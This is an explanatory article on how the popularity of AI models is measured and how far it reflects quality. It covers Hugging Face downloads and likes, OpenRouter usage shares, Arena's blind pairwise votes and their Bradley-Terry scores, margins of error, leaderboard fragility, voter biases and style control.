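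The smaller gains may not be real. With 2,500 questions, a score of 78% has a standard error of about 0.8 points, which is as large as the difference between the official and best versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The best of several hundred scores is also usually partly due to luck. A few of the gems may also have been trained on some of the test questions. Neither problem could easily explain the 14-point gain in the Mistral family.

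Testing every version in a family on 50 questions and picking the top scorer is an unreliable way to find a gem. In three of the four families, this did worse on average than taking the official version, because with so many candidates the top scorer was often a mediocre model that had scored well by chance. Kahana and colleagues did much better with the same number of questions by allocating them differently. They tested all the versions on the same few questions, immediately cut the field to 100, and used the remaining questions to tell the good ones apart. On average, the version they chose ranked between second and fourth in its family.

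That still takes tens of thousands of answers for one family of models. A company with a large project might find this worthwhile, but for most users the official version is a reasonable choice, whether they pick it because it is popular or because they trust its developer.

### What popular models have in common

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, looked for features associated with popularity across the whole site. They began in February 2026 with about 2.7 million models and removed those that were less than six months old, were smaller than 300 megabytes or had fewer than two likes. The likes filter removed 93% of the models that had passed the other two, leaving 66,909.

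Among these, downloads and likes had a rank correlation of 0.36. This is a much better estimate than the near-zero figures from the snapshot's top models, although it leaves out the many models with no likes.

Downloads and likes can diverge, as they do for compressed copies of models. These "quantized" versions store each weight with less precision so that the model fits on a smaller computer. They made up 31% of the models with few likes but only 15% of the most liked, while the difference between the less and more downloaded models was negligible. Wu and colleagues suggest that people download the compressed copy but like the original.

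The clearest difference between popular and unpopular models was in their documentation. The 10% with the most downloads had more code examples and links to papers, and their median description length was 451 words, compared with 234 for the bottom 80%. Wu and colleagues trained a program to recognise popular models from 26 such features, none of which measured how well the model worked. Given one popular and one unpopular model, it ranked the popular one higher about 86% of the time.

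People may not be choosing models for their documentation. Teams that build good models may also write good documentation, and they may add to it once a model becomes popular and users start asking questions. Wu and colleagues didn't test the models' performance or measure how well known their makers were.

Among sentiment models, Kadasi and colleagues found that the share of a model's description that was fully filled in correlated at 0.62 with its downloads, but only at 0.02 to 0.23 with its performance as downloaded. Users may be right to favor well-documented models, since a model that nobody has explained is hard to use. For 23% of the 500 sentiment models, it wasn't clear which output meant "positive".

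### How downloads grow

Testing whether an early lead brings further downloads requires following models over time, but Hugging Face doesn't publish past download counts for other people's models. Bhandari, Chen and Gao therefore began recording the totals every day in September 2024. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) reports that 249 of 714,018 models accounted for 80% of all downloads.

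Kahana and colleagues report an even higher concentration, with 0.0015% of models receiving 95% of downloads. That would be about 30 models out of two million, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier count. Perhaps they meant a fraction of 0.0015 (0.15%), or about 3,000 models.

For most of their analysis, Bhandari and colleagues used a different measure of popularity, the number of fine-tuned versions that other people had made from a model. They borrowed a formula that describes how scientific papers collect citations. The number of versions after *t* months is:

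*c* = exp[λ × Φ((ln *t* − μ)/σ)] − 1

Here Φ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, μ and σ set when and how gradually it rises, and λ is called the model's fitness. As time passes, the count of versions approaches exp(λ) − 1, which is about 19 if λ is 3 and 147 if λ is 5.

This formula builds in cumulative advantage. It implies a growth rate of λ × (*c* + 1) multiplied by a term that depends only on the model's age. A model with 99 versions therefore gains new ones ten times as fast as a model of the same age and fitness with 9, much as songs with more balls in the urn attracted more listeners.

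The formula fitted most models reasonably well, but this is only weak evidence that a model's popularity makes it more popular. With three adjustable numbers for each model, the formula can match almost any count that rises and then levels off, including one that rises because people independently discover a good model. For some models, the best fit had a λ of 100,000 or more, which implies a final count with over 40,000 digits. "Fitness" can't be used to measure quality because Bhandari and colleagues calculated it from each model's popularity.

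The formula did badly on downloads. It predicted from 20 days of data that DeepSeek-R1 would reach 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days. That is more than 500 million a month, over 40 times GPT-2's count in the September 2025 snapshot.

### Evidence from other software

Studies of ordinary software come closer to showing the effect of a visible download count. Duan, Gu and Whinston (2005), in *Analysis of Herding on the Internet*, followed programs on CNET Download.com, a site that displayed total downloads and listed the most popular titles. All the programs were free to download, so price did not affect users' choices. The researchers compared each program with itself over 24 days, so quality differences that stayed constant during that time cannot explain the results.

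Among programs that remove spyware, more earlier downloads went with a larger share of the day's downloads. For a brand-new program, an extra million downloads went with an estimated increase of about 4.5 percentage points in that share, and the effect shrank to nothing after about 650 days. Users' ratings made no detectable difference. But anything else that made a program better known, such as a good magazine review, would also have raised both its total downloads and its daily share.

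Their full study, *Informational Cascades and Software Adoption on the Internet* (2009), has a better argument. Downloads jumped or dropped when a program's rank changed. Quality and fame usually change gradually, so a sudden change in downloads suggests that the rank itself mattered. As in Music Lab, though, the program's new position on the page could be responsible instead. Reviews had no effect on the most popular program and an effect that grew further down the ranking, as we would expect if people stop looking for other information once they see a clear leader.

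The best causal evidence comes from *Hits and Misses* (1996), for which Hanson and Putler picked programs at random from the software library of America Online, an early internet service, and inflated their download counts. These programs then got more real downloads than similar ones whose counts the researchers had left alone. Because the choice was random, neither quality nor age can explain the result. Nobody seems to have published a similar experiment on a model hub.

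Such an experiment might not turn out the same way. In *Culling the Herd*, Godinho de Matos and colleagues (2016) randomly changed the displayed number of likes for films on a paid rental service. The likes affected what people rented, but there was little sign of lasting herding. *Culling the Herd* tentatively suggests that customers already knew something about the films from elsewhere. Developers choosing between famous models are in a similar position, since they can read test results and reviews. Those choosing among a thousand obscure sentiment models are more like the users of America Online.

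People sometimes fake popularity. GitHub, the main site for sharing program code, lets users give projects a star, which works like a like. In *4.5 Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024), He, Yang and colleagues looked for groups of accounts that behaved suspiciously. Most of the fake stars they found promoted short-lived projects that contained malicious software, but some went to AI projects. They also found that fake stars attracted real ones for less than two months, then became a burden to the projects.

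Downloads should be easier to fake than likes or stars, which require an account, because Hugging Face counts repeated download requests from the same user. This doesn't mean the counts of leading models are fake. A model with ten million downloads a month would gain little from a few thousand more, but the same number would move an unknown model past nearly everything else on the site.

### Share of paid use

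Share-of-use rankings such as OpenRouter's come closer to measuring approval than download counts, which don't show whether people kept a model after trying it. OpenRouter's customers pay for what they use and can switch to another provider's model fairly easily. If they are still sending requests to a model months later, they have probably found it good enough for the price.

The ranking's main problem is that it counts text instead of customers. Suppose 1,000 customers each process a million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) in a month with an expensive model, while one company uses a cheap model to sort three billion tokens of old emails in the same month. The cheap model processes 75% of the tokens but has only one customer. If the expensive model costs $10 per million tokens and the cheap one costs 50 cents, the expensive model has 87% of the spending, so either could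 fairly be called more popular.

A model also rises in such a ranking if it writes longer answers, whether or not users want them. Free trials raise a model's share even if no one would pay for it. Once a developer makes a model the default in an app, perhaps after carefully comparing several, every user of the app adds to the model's share.

Price doesn't distort the ranking if the question is which model gives the best value, because a cheap model that does the job deserves its high share. But that share is weak evidence of which model makes the fewest mistakes. The ranking also leaves out customers who buy directly from a provider or run a model on their own computers, and these may well include the largest users.

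Paying customers can still follow the crowd, since they can see the ranking before they choose a model. But paying gives them a reason to leave if the popular model turns out to be bad. They probably leave more often when they can easily spot its mistakes. A programmer will soon notice code that doesn't run, but a wrong fact in a summary may go unnoticed for months.

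## What blind votes between two models measure

Arena's blind votes block most of the ways popularity reinforced itself in Music Lab. Arena combines the votes into one score per model. These scores have been fairly stable, but they separate the best models much less clearly than a numbered list suggests.

### How a vote works

Arena's voters see answers from two unnamed models. They pick one, call a tie or mark both as bad, and only then learn the models' names. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) explains that voters can continue the conversation with both models before they vote.

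Arena tries to filter out votes from conversations in which a model's identity leaked, for example if the model gave its own name. Since September 2025, it has also removed votes from people whose voting patterns look arbitrary.

Arena picks the models and hides their names, so popularity can't directly affect which models voters try or how they judge the answers. Even Music Lab's independent group picked songs by title, whereas every Arena voter gets both answers. A blind vote therefore measures which of two answers to the same request a voter prefers. In this section, a better model means one that wins more of these comparisons.

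Taking part in more votes doesn't raise a model's score either. According to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's rankings on a Chinese technology site, Claude Opus 4.6 had taken part in 84,188 votes by late November and Claude Fable 5.2 in 5,216, but both had 1,503 points. On a download chart, a model with sixteen times as many downloads as another would rank far above it.

Popularity could still affect votes indirectly. People who use one assistant every day may come to think that a good answer looks like its answers. Arena could measure how much blinding matters by showing a random half of voters the models' names before they vote.

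Votes from Arena's direct chats, in which visitors talk to a model they have picked by name, are less isolated from popularity. In March 2026 Arena began turning a tenth of these sessions into contests between two randomly chosen models, and since May the votes have counted towards the rankings. Arena found that voters favoured the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the one that wrote the earlier replies. The second bias can let popularity influence the votes. If most visitors chose to chat with Google's models, other Google models would have an advantage in most of the contests that followed.

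Arena estimates both biases and removes them when it calculates the text scores. This should work well on average, but Arena seems to assume that the advantage is the same size for every company. If the size varies, some of the advantage will remain in the scores.

### From votes to scores

A Bradley-Terry score is a rating chosen so that the difference between two models' scores predicts how they will do against each other. If *R*ₐ and *R*ᵦ are the scores of models A and B, the formula is:

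A's expected result against B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−(*R*ₐ − *R*ᵦ)/400))

A win counts as 1, a tie as one half and a loss as 0. The 400 only sets the scale, so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The starting point is arbitrary, since only differences matter. Arena set it by giving an old open-weight model, Mixtral 8x7B, 1,114 points (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*).

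A computer finds the scores that make the recorded votes as likely as possible. The formula also lets Arena compare models that voters have never compared directly. If A beats B at odds of two to one, and B beats C at two to one, the formula implies that A beats C at four to one, or 80% of the time. Arena needs these indirect comparisons because its 427 text models make 90,951 possible pairs, too many to test one by one.

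A lead of 100 points gives an expected result of 64%, counting each tie as half a win. In the sample that Jung and colleagues studied, 27.5% of votes had no winner. If those count as ties, they contribute 13.75 of the 64 percentage points, and the higher-rated model gets the other 50.25 by winning outright. It would then win about 69% of the votes that had a winner.

The leading models are much closer than 100 points. The table shows how Gemini 4 Carbon, first in the text ranking of 22 November 2026, should do against four others, using the scores on Arena's page:

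| Opponent | Score | Carbon's lead | Carbon's expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (2nd) | 1,520 | 7 | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (10th) | 1,501 | 26 | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,436 | 91 | 63% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 1,305 | 222 | 78% |

Someone who switched from the tenth-ranked model to the first would hardly notice the difference in a day's use, at least on the kinds of requests that Arena's visitors make. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which Arena recommends as a solid model at a hundredth of the price, would still get 37% of the votes against the leader.

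In early September the top ten were even closer, covering 15 points according to IT之家, so the first-place model would have got about 52% of the votes against the tenth. Google's new models have since widened the gaps at the top a little, while the older models' scores have barely changed. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 were in the top ten both times, and none of their scores changed by more than three points. The order at the top was also steady in the last week of November, when IT之家 again reported scores of 1,527, 1,520, 1,512 and 1,512 for the first four places.

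### Who is really first

Arena publishes a margin of error with each score. In IT之家's table, Carbon has 1,527 ± 10 points from 4,262 votes and Argon has 1,520 ± 5 from 27,193. Squaring the two margins, adding them and taking the square root gives a margin of about 11 for the gap between the models. The gap is 7 ± 11 points, so Argon could well be the better model. Carbon's lead over the tenth model is 26 ± 11, which is too large to attribute to chance.

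The margins narrow slowly as votes come in, because halving a margin takes about four times as many votes. Claude Fable 5.1 had 1,504 ± 11 points in early September, after 2,906 votes. By late November it had 1,503 ± 5, after 22,408 votes.

Differences in rank within the margin of error mean very little. Arena's page puts Claude Fable 5.2 eighth, just behind Claude Opus 4.6, while IT之家's table for the same week reverses their order. The gap between their scores is zero, give or take about 10 points, and even a 10-point lead would give Fable 5.2 an expected result of only 51% against Opus 4.6. The margin of error is therefore too small to hide a big improvement over the older model.

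Huang and colleagues tested how few votes they would have to remove to change the leader of a ranking. They estimated how much each vote supported the leader's position, removed the most influential votes and recalculated all the scores. On data from Chatbot Arena, removing 0.003% of the votes was enough to put a different model first.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, also tried reversing votes, and compared several rankings:

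| Ranking | Votes or games | Removals needed to change first place | Reversals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (a sample) | 57,477 | 5 (0.01%) | 3 (0.01%) |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 29,849 | 50 (0.17%) | 25 (0.08%) |
| WebDev Arena (building web pages) | 10,501 | 179 (1.70%) | 12 (0.11%) |
| MT-Bench (a fixed set of questions) | 3,355 | 92 (2.74%) | 46 (1.37%) |
| NBA basketball, 50 teams | 109,892 | 24 (0.02%) | 15 (0.01%) |

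The figure of 179 looks odd, since reversing a vote should have only about twice the effect of removing it. The search is approximate, so a smaller set of votes might have worked.

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is more robust because it uses expert judges and carefully written questions. That may be part of the reason, but they also found that a ranking's sensitivity depends on how close the scores are. When two competitors are almost level, a few results can decide which one is first. Inexpert judges can't explain why the basketball ranking is nearly as fragile as Chatbot Arena's.

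A rough calculation for the current leader, Carbon, shows the same thing. When opponents are evenly matched, turning one of a model's wins into a loss lowers its score by about 695 points divided by its number of votes. For Carbon that is 0.16 points, so about 43 reversals would erase its seven-point lead. Those reversals are 1% of Carbon's votes but less than 0.0005% of the 9.2 million votes in the ranking, nearly all of which didn't involve Carbon.

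Chance alone could easily have the same effect. In 4,262 even contests, the number of wins will usually be within 64 of the average, and 64 votes are worth about 10 points, the margin of error Arena gives. For honest votes, then, these striking percentages add little to the margins of error. Random changes barely affected the order in Oyarhoseini and colleagues' tests, and it took 13 times as many changes, on average, to lift a model above the one ahead of it by more than their margins of error. The small number of changes needed is more worrying if someone can tamper with votes, because they can pick the ones that matter.

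### Voters became harder to please

Pooling votes from different months into one score assumes that people's judgments stay the same. Chen and colleagues tested this with votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept only contests between models that hadn't changed, which were either open-weight or published by the provider as fixed, dated versions. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs.

People became much harsher. Within the same pair of models, the share of votes cast for "both answers are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and it averaged 17.1% over the whole period. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes both in mid-2023 and in 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

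The share also rose by 1.30 points a month on easy English requests, so harder questions don't seem to explain all of the rise. It also rose while the website's design stayed the same. Fussier people joining could explain only part of the rise at most, because votes from the same network address became harsher by 1.90 points a month. Newcomers were also harsher on their first vote than earlier newcomers had been.

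Chen and colleagues think people's standards rose as they got used to better AI. This is plausible, although the data can't separate this effect from that of anything else that grew steadily over the same months. Seeing a strong model in one vote didn't make people harsher in the next, so if better models do raise standards, they do it gradually.

The choice between two answers was much steadier. In 2024 the stronger model won 66.5% of the votes that picked a winner, with no trend over time. The data rule out a change of more than about two points either way over those seven and a half months, while "both are bad" verdicts rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share fell in 2023, by up to 9 points at one stage, but only 8% of the votes are from that year, and they involve a small set of early models.

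Between May 2023 and August 2024, the average model on Arena gained 245 points, and would have been expected to score about 78% against the average model of May 2023. Yet the share of all Arena votes that said both answers were bad barely changed, from 19.4% to 20.6%. Someone who tracked only that share would have missed the progress, which is a good reason to ask people which answer is better instead of whether an answer is good.

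Rising standards can still affect the scores. Chen and colleagues count "both are bad" as a tie when they calculate ratings, and ties pull two models' scores together. Suppose the better of two models keeps winning 66.5% of the votes that aren't ties, but the share of such votes falls from 70% to 56%, about as much as it fell in 2024. If a tie counts as half a win, the better model's average result drops from 62% to 59%. The order stays the same, but the gap between the two scores shrinks from 82 points to 65. So closer scores among the leading models on Arena don't prove that the models have become more alike.

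### Models from the same family

The Bradley-Terry formula gives each model a single number, which is used to predict its results against every opponent. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested whether one number is enough, using 1.8 million Arena votes from 2023 and 2024. The formula worked very well for unrelated models, whose results in direct contests almost perfectly matched those implied by their records against shared opponents.

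The formula did worse when the models were related. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 contests that had a winner, but their records against the same other models implied 60.3%.

Bakshi and colleagues connect this to an old problem in the theory of choice. Someone choosing between two recordings of the same piece of music compares the few details that differ, so a slightly better recording wins quite often. If the recordings are of different pieces, the choice depends mostly on taste, and a small difference in quality matters less.

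Suppose a voter's opinion of an answer depends on the model's strength and some luck with the particular request. Two versions of one model will often be lucky or unlucky on the same requests, because they learned from similar material. This shared luck cancels out when a voter compares them, so the difference in strength decides more of the votes than it would between unrelated models.

Bakshi and colleagues measured how much larger the score gap would have to be to explain the results between related models:

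| Relationship | Ignoring ties | Counting ties as half a win |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 times | 1.19 times |
| Sizes of one generation, such as Llama 3 8B and 70B | 1.26 times | 1.10 times |
| Same company, different generations | 1.12 times | 1.06 times |

A figure of 1.37 turns a predicted 55% into 57%, or 70% into 76%. The effect is smaller in the second column, which counts ties as Arena does, partly because related models tie more often. About 44% of votes between versions of one model were ties, compared with 35% for unrelated models. A later sample, from 2025, showed an effect in the same direction but was too small to give precise figures.

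The effect seems to come mostly from similar wording and layout. In the 2025 sample, similarity in wording between two models' answers predicted how one-sided the votes were so well that knowing which company made each model added almost nothing. In the older data, the company still mattered after accounting for wording.

Correcting for family relationships between models hardly changed the 2024 leaderboard. The average model moved by 2.2 points and none by more than 8, because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. But a similar correction, based on how alike the answers were, moved some models in the 2025 sample by up to 21 points. Only 26 points separate first from tenth place on the current leaderboard, so an adjustment that size could reorder the top ten even if most of the list stayed the same.

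The problem matters more to a provider comparing its new version with the old one, because Arena's scores will usually make the two look more evenly matched than they are. Bakshi and colleagues calculate that about 260 direct votes would typically measure the win rate to within three points, whereas scores based on other opponents would stay about 2.5 points off no matter how many votes were cast. But this understatement of gaps can't explain why Claude Fable 5.2 is level with Claude Opus 4.6, because multiplying a gap of zero by 1.12 still gives zero.

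Blind votes between two answers have one advantage over download counts when models are related. On a hub, a new version can take users away from the original, which then looks less popular even though it is as good as before. Bakshi and colleagues tested for this effect by asking four language models to choose among three answers. Some sets had answers from a model, its close relative and an outsider. In others, an unrelated model of similar strength replaced the relative. The odds of choosing the outsider over the first model were about 10% higher when the relative was present. When they compared choices on the same request, the difference was only about 3% and could have been zero. Arena's contests are between two models, so a relative can't take votes from a model that is competing with another one.

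### What the margins of error leave out

Arena's published margins of error show only how much a score might have differed if similar visitors had cast a different set of votes on similar requests.

Even that range may be somewhat too narrow. In the 2024 data, Bakshi and colleagues found that the variance in results between pairs of models was 71% higher than the formula and chance would explain. In the 2025 sample it was 13% higher. A margin calculated by assuming the formula is exactly right would need to be about 31% wider for the 2024 data and 6% wider for the 2025 sample.

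Votes also come from fewer people than the totals suggest. In Chen and colleagues' data, the most active 1% of network addresses cast 22% of the votes. If those people share unusual tastes, 10,000 of their votes are much weaker evidence than 10,000 votes from different people.

The margins of error also don't account for biases that more votes would not remove, such as a general preference for a certain style of answer. Nor do they account for unequal treatment of providers or deliberate manipulation.

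A model's score also depends on the mix of requests, because it is an average over whatever people ask. The contests that Arena inserts into direct chats involve longer and harder requests, and more programming, than its other contests. Adding them could therefore change a score even if the models and voters stayed the same.

The order can change a lot with the task. In the November ranking for building web pages, IT之家 lists Claude Fable 5.2 first and Gemini 4 Carbon fourth. The first and tenth models there were 81 points apart, so the first would be expected to get about 61% of the votes against the tenth, compared with 54% in the text ranking. Voters may separate the models more clearly because they can see at once whether a web page looks right, or the models may differ more at this task.

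## Whether voters prefer the better answer

Blind voting removes most of the influence of popularity, so a model's Arena score mainly reflects how much its answers appeal to voters. An appealing answer can still be wrong, and whether voters notice depends on what they asked and how much they know.

### What a voter can check

LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories* includes a real request from a visitor who wanted Python code that takes today's date and returns the start and end of a three-month period. The visitor added that 9 June 2025 should give 1 June and 31 August. Suppose the code in one answer finds the end date by adding 90 days to the first of the month. It will return 30 August, and a visitor who runs it will see the mistake even if the explanation is good.

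Another visitor asked how to enforce an adjudication order in India, "in depth with sources". Suppose one answer cites three real court cases and the other cites eight, two of which don't exist. A lawyer could find the fake cases in a few minutes, but most other people would probably prefer the answer with more sources.

If someone asks for a funny toast for their sister's wedding, there is no correct answer to check. A voter who laughs at only one of the toasts knows which is funnier to them, but their vote may still mislead people with a different sense of humour. Tastes can differ widely, as they did between Music Lab's two pools of listeners, whose tastes in songs correlated at only 0.37.

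Voters seem to adjust their standards to the task. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) found that Arena's voters cared most about accuracy, clarity, thoroughness and concision in computing. In the arts and humanities, they gave those qualities less weight than usual and gave more to creativity, humour and engaging writing.

### How often the correct answer wins

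Jung and colleagues tested this directly with 2,143 mathematical problems from Arena that had a definite answer, using two language models to mark the responses. In 23% of cases, one response was right and the other wrong. Voters chose the right one 74% of the time, and some of the remaining votes may have been ties. Many of the mistakes involved exact calculations, such as taxes, discount rates and square roots. Voters could have checked some of these with a calculator, so people don't always check answers even when they can.

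Both responses were right in 67% of the contests, and voters still chose a winner in 56% of those. This limits how much readers can learn about accuracy from a ranking. Suppose model A solves 90% of problems and model B solves 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Only A is right on 18% of the problems, and only B on 8%. If voters pick the right answer 74% of the time when only one model is right, and split evenly otherwise, A will get about 52% of the votes and lead by 17 rating points. If voters always preferred the right answer, A would get 55% and lead by 35 points. Even that lead is modest for a model that makes half as many mistakes, because the two models are both right or both wrong on about three quarters of the problems.

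Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, studied a broader set of 128,317 contests in English from 2024 and 2025. A language model scored the accuracy of each answer from 0 to 10. Fradkin and colleagues then estimated how accuracy and style affected the votes, holding the other measured features equal. These are the results for a voter with average tastes:

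| Two answers that are otherwise alike | Chance that the first wins |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of 7 against accuracy of 3 | 73% |
| Accuracy of 10 against accuracy of 7 | 57% |
| One standard deviation longer (roughly three times as long) | 60% |
| With a table against without one | 54% |

Voters seem to punish bad mistakes but forgive small ones. By these estimates, an answer scoring 7 would win slightly more than half the time against a perfect answer a third as long.

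Fradkin and colleagues also estimate that 16% of users give no weight to accuracy. This figure is less certain, because the language model that scored the answers for accuracy made errors. A second model put only 81% of the answers in the same broad band of accuracy, and a voter who correctly disagreed with the first model would seem not to care about accuracy. A single contest also reveals little about two models, because differences between models' averages account for only 9% of the variation in accuracy scores. The rest is between answers from the same model.

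Human experts have checked smaller samples. In *Search Arena* (2025), which collected votes on models that search the web, three experts judged 100 contests and agreed with the users 68% of the time, excluding ties. Guessing would give 50%. The experts, rather than the users, may have been wrong in some of the other 32%. If a user and an expert each picked the better answer 80% of the time, independently of each other, they would agree in 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of cases.

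In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji gave crowd workers, experts and language models answers with deliberate flaws. The judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that, in a check of 50 conversations, nine of the twelve answers that made factual claims contained at least one error. Two users had picked the option with the most mistakes. But an expert on Italian comics kept testing a model until they caught it making something up. Most of the conversations were about things like recipes, places to visit and feelings rather than facts, so factual accuracy may hardly matter for many votes.

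### Length, formatting and tone

The French government runs a similar voting site called Compar:IA, where people compare answers in French. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 of its votes that picked a winner. They measured the answers as they stood when the user voted, and compared the effects of several features at once. A one-standard-deviation difference in a feature went with these increases in the odds of winning:

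- 17% for a more varied vocabulary, measured by the share of different words in each stretch of 50
- 11% for more bold text
- 8% for greater length
- 7% for more headings

An 11% increase in the odds raises a 50% chance of winning to 53%. These effects are small for any one vote, but they can add up if a model always writes in the same style. They are also hard to separate, because long answers tend to have more headings and bold text. When the length and language measures are left out, bold text seemed to raise the odds by about 20%.

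Bold text raised a response's odds of winning the vote by 16% when people voted after one exchange, but by only 3% when they continued the conversation before voting. People who continue may read more carefully. But they also choose whether to continue, and they may be asking about different things.

Tone seems to matter less than length, on average. In Fradkin and colleagues' estimates, a positive tone made almost no difference to an English answer's chances of winning, and tentative language reduced them slightly. Users disagreed a lot about emoji and tables. Emoji helped a little overall, but 46% of users disliked them. 42% preferred answers without tables, while only 9% preferred shorter answers.

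### How style control works

Arena tries to correct for some of these effects with a method called style control. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the original version, which covered length, headings, bold text and lists. It works like this:

1. For each contest, take the difference between the two answers in each feature and divide it by their total. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 20/1,020, or 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 20/60, or 0.33.
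2. Rescale these differences so that the features are comparable.
3. Add them to the Bradley-Terry regression, which otherwise uses only the identities of the two models.
4. Fit the models' strengths and the effects of style together, and rank the models by strength alone.

The natural logarithm of the odds that A beats B becomes:

*β*ₐ − *β*ᵦ + *γ*₁*z*₁ + *γ*₂*z*₂ + *γ*₃*z*₃ + *γ*₄*z*₄

Each *β* is a model's strength, each *z* is the difference between two answers in one style feature, and each *γ* is the effect of that feature. If every *z* is zero, only the strengths remain. The adjusted scores therefore predict how two models would do if their answers had the same length and amount of formatting.

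The regression can separate style from strength because a model's style varies from one request to the next. If model A beats model B more often when A's answer is longer than usual for that pairing, the regression attributes the extra wins to length.

Length had by far the largest effect in 2024, with a *γ* of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. A model whose answer was one standard deviation longer in relative terms would win 56% of the time against an equally strong model, as if it had an extra 43 points. If model A gets 60% of the votes against model B, a lead of 70 points, and A's answers are usually longer by this amount, then with length held equal A's expected share would fall to about 54%, a lead of 27 points.

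Some models' ranks changed a lot under style control:

| Model | Original rank | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

Arena later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone, as Chen, Chiang and colleagues explain in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*.

Rank changes can be even larger on Compar:IA, where Zilinskas and colleagues found that controlling for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. On the live site in July 2026, style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th. Anyone quoting a model's rank should therefore say which version of the ranking it comes from.

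### Whether style is part of quality

A numbered list can make a recipe easier to follow, and a longer answer may include a step that a shorter one left out. If people vote for these answers because they are more useful, style control removes some of the quality it is supposed to reveal. LMSYS acknowledged this problem in 2024, noting that explaining the reasoning behind an answer to a reasoning question can make it both longer and better. Arena raises a similar problem with tone, since positive answers might also tend to be good ones.

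Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether style control brings a ranking closer to benchmarks that don't use votes. The table shows rank correlations for four of the seven they used:

| Benchmark | Models compared | Original ranking | Formatting held equal | Length and language also held equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (many tests combined) | 38 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 32 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
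| LiveBench (varied tasks) | 17 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 10 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.54 |

Controlling for formatting slightly lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks, although chance could explain each difference. If formatting were only a distraction, we would expect controlling for it to raise the correlations.

This is some evidence against treating style as pure bias, but it isn't decisive. More capable models tend to format more, so the amount of bold text could help predict a model's test scores even if it didn't help readers. The models that moved furthest on the live site were also missing from the main comparison. A better test would show people the same content with different formatting. Until someone runs one, Zilinskas and colleagues' suggestion to publish both rankings seems sensible.

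The original correlations of 0.72 and 0.75 suggest that votes follow capability fairly well across a wide range of models. The correlation is probably weaker among models of similar strength, because narrowing the range of capability tends to lower it.

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) compared Arena's ranking of 22 models with rankings by an automated judge on 750 requests. The average Kendall's correlation was 0.48, so the rankings agreed on about 74% of pairs. Kendall's correlation is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. This doesn't show that the voters were wrong where the rankings differed, because the judge was a language model with biases of its own and the requests were harder than Arena's usual mix.

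A voting ranking can also differ from a benchmark because people ask for different things from what the benchmark tests. *Computer Agent Arena* collected 2,201 votes on 12 agents that operate a computer. The resulting order was very different from that on standard benchmarks, but voters still rewarded correctness most.

### Who votes and what they ask

Arena's voters are people who choose to visit a site for comparing AI models, and their requests reflect this. In the sample Jung and colleagues studied, about 30% of requests were about programming or AI, and 205 were versions of a well-known trick question about how many times the letter "r" appears in "strawberry". More than 1,000 were just greetings, such as "hi there". Voters picked a winner in 79% of those contests, although the replies were often nearly the same.

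Jung and colleagues also ranked the models by topic and compared each ranking with the overall one. The rank correlation was above 0.93 for home maintenance and applied engineering, but only 0.60 for processing and analysing data. None of the eight Claude models in the sample was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data work. MiniMax-M1 was 19th overall and first in mathematics. A company that wants to automate its spreadsheets could easily choose the wrong model if it used the overall ranking.

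Some requests also have no answer that everyone would consider better. In 81 contests about political or historical disputes, one answer took a side and the other presented several views. The answers that took a side won 54% of the time, which could easily be due to chance. But if the voters on a site share a political outlook, the ranking may favour models whose answers reflect it.

### Rankings for experts and particular professions

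In November 2025 LMArena launched a separate ranking for expert requests. A language model classifies each request, without the answers, by whether it seems to come from someone with advanced knowledge of the subject. About 5.5% of requests qualify.

The expert ranking separates the leading models more clearly. LMArena reports that the top 30 models spanned 84 points on expert requests, compared with an average of 56 in random samples of all requests with the same number of votes. According to LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 had 1,460 and 1,465 points on general requests in December 2025, but 1,545 and 1,440 on expert requests. Those scores correspond to Claude getting 49% of the votes against Grok on general requests and 65% on expert requests.

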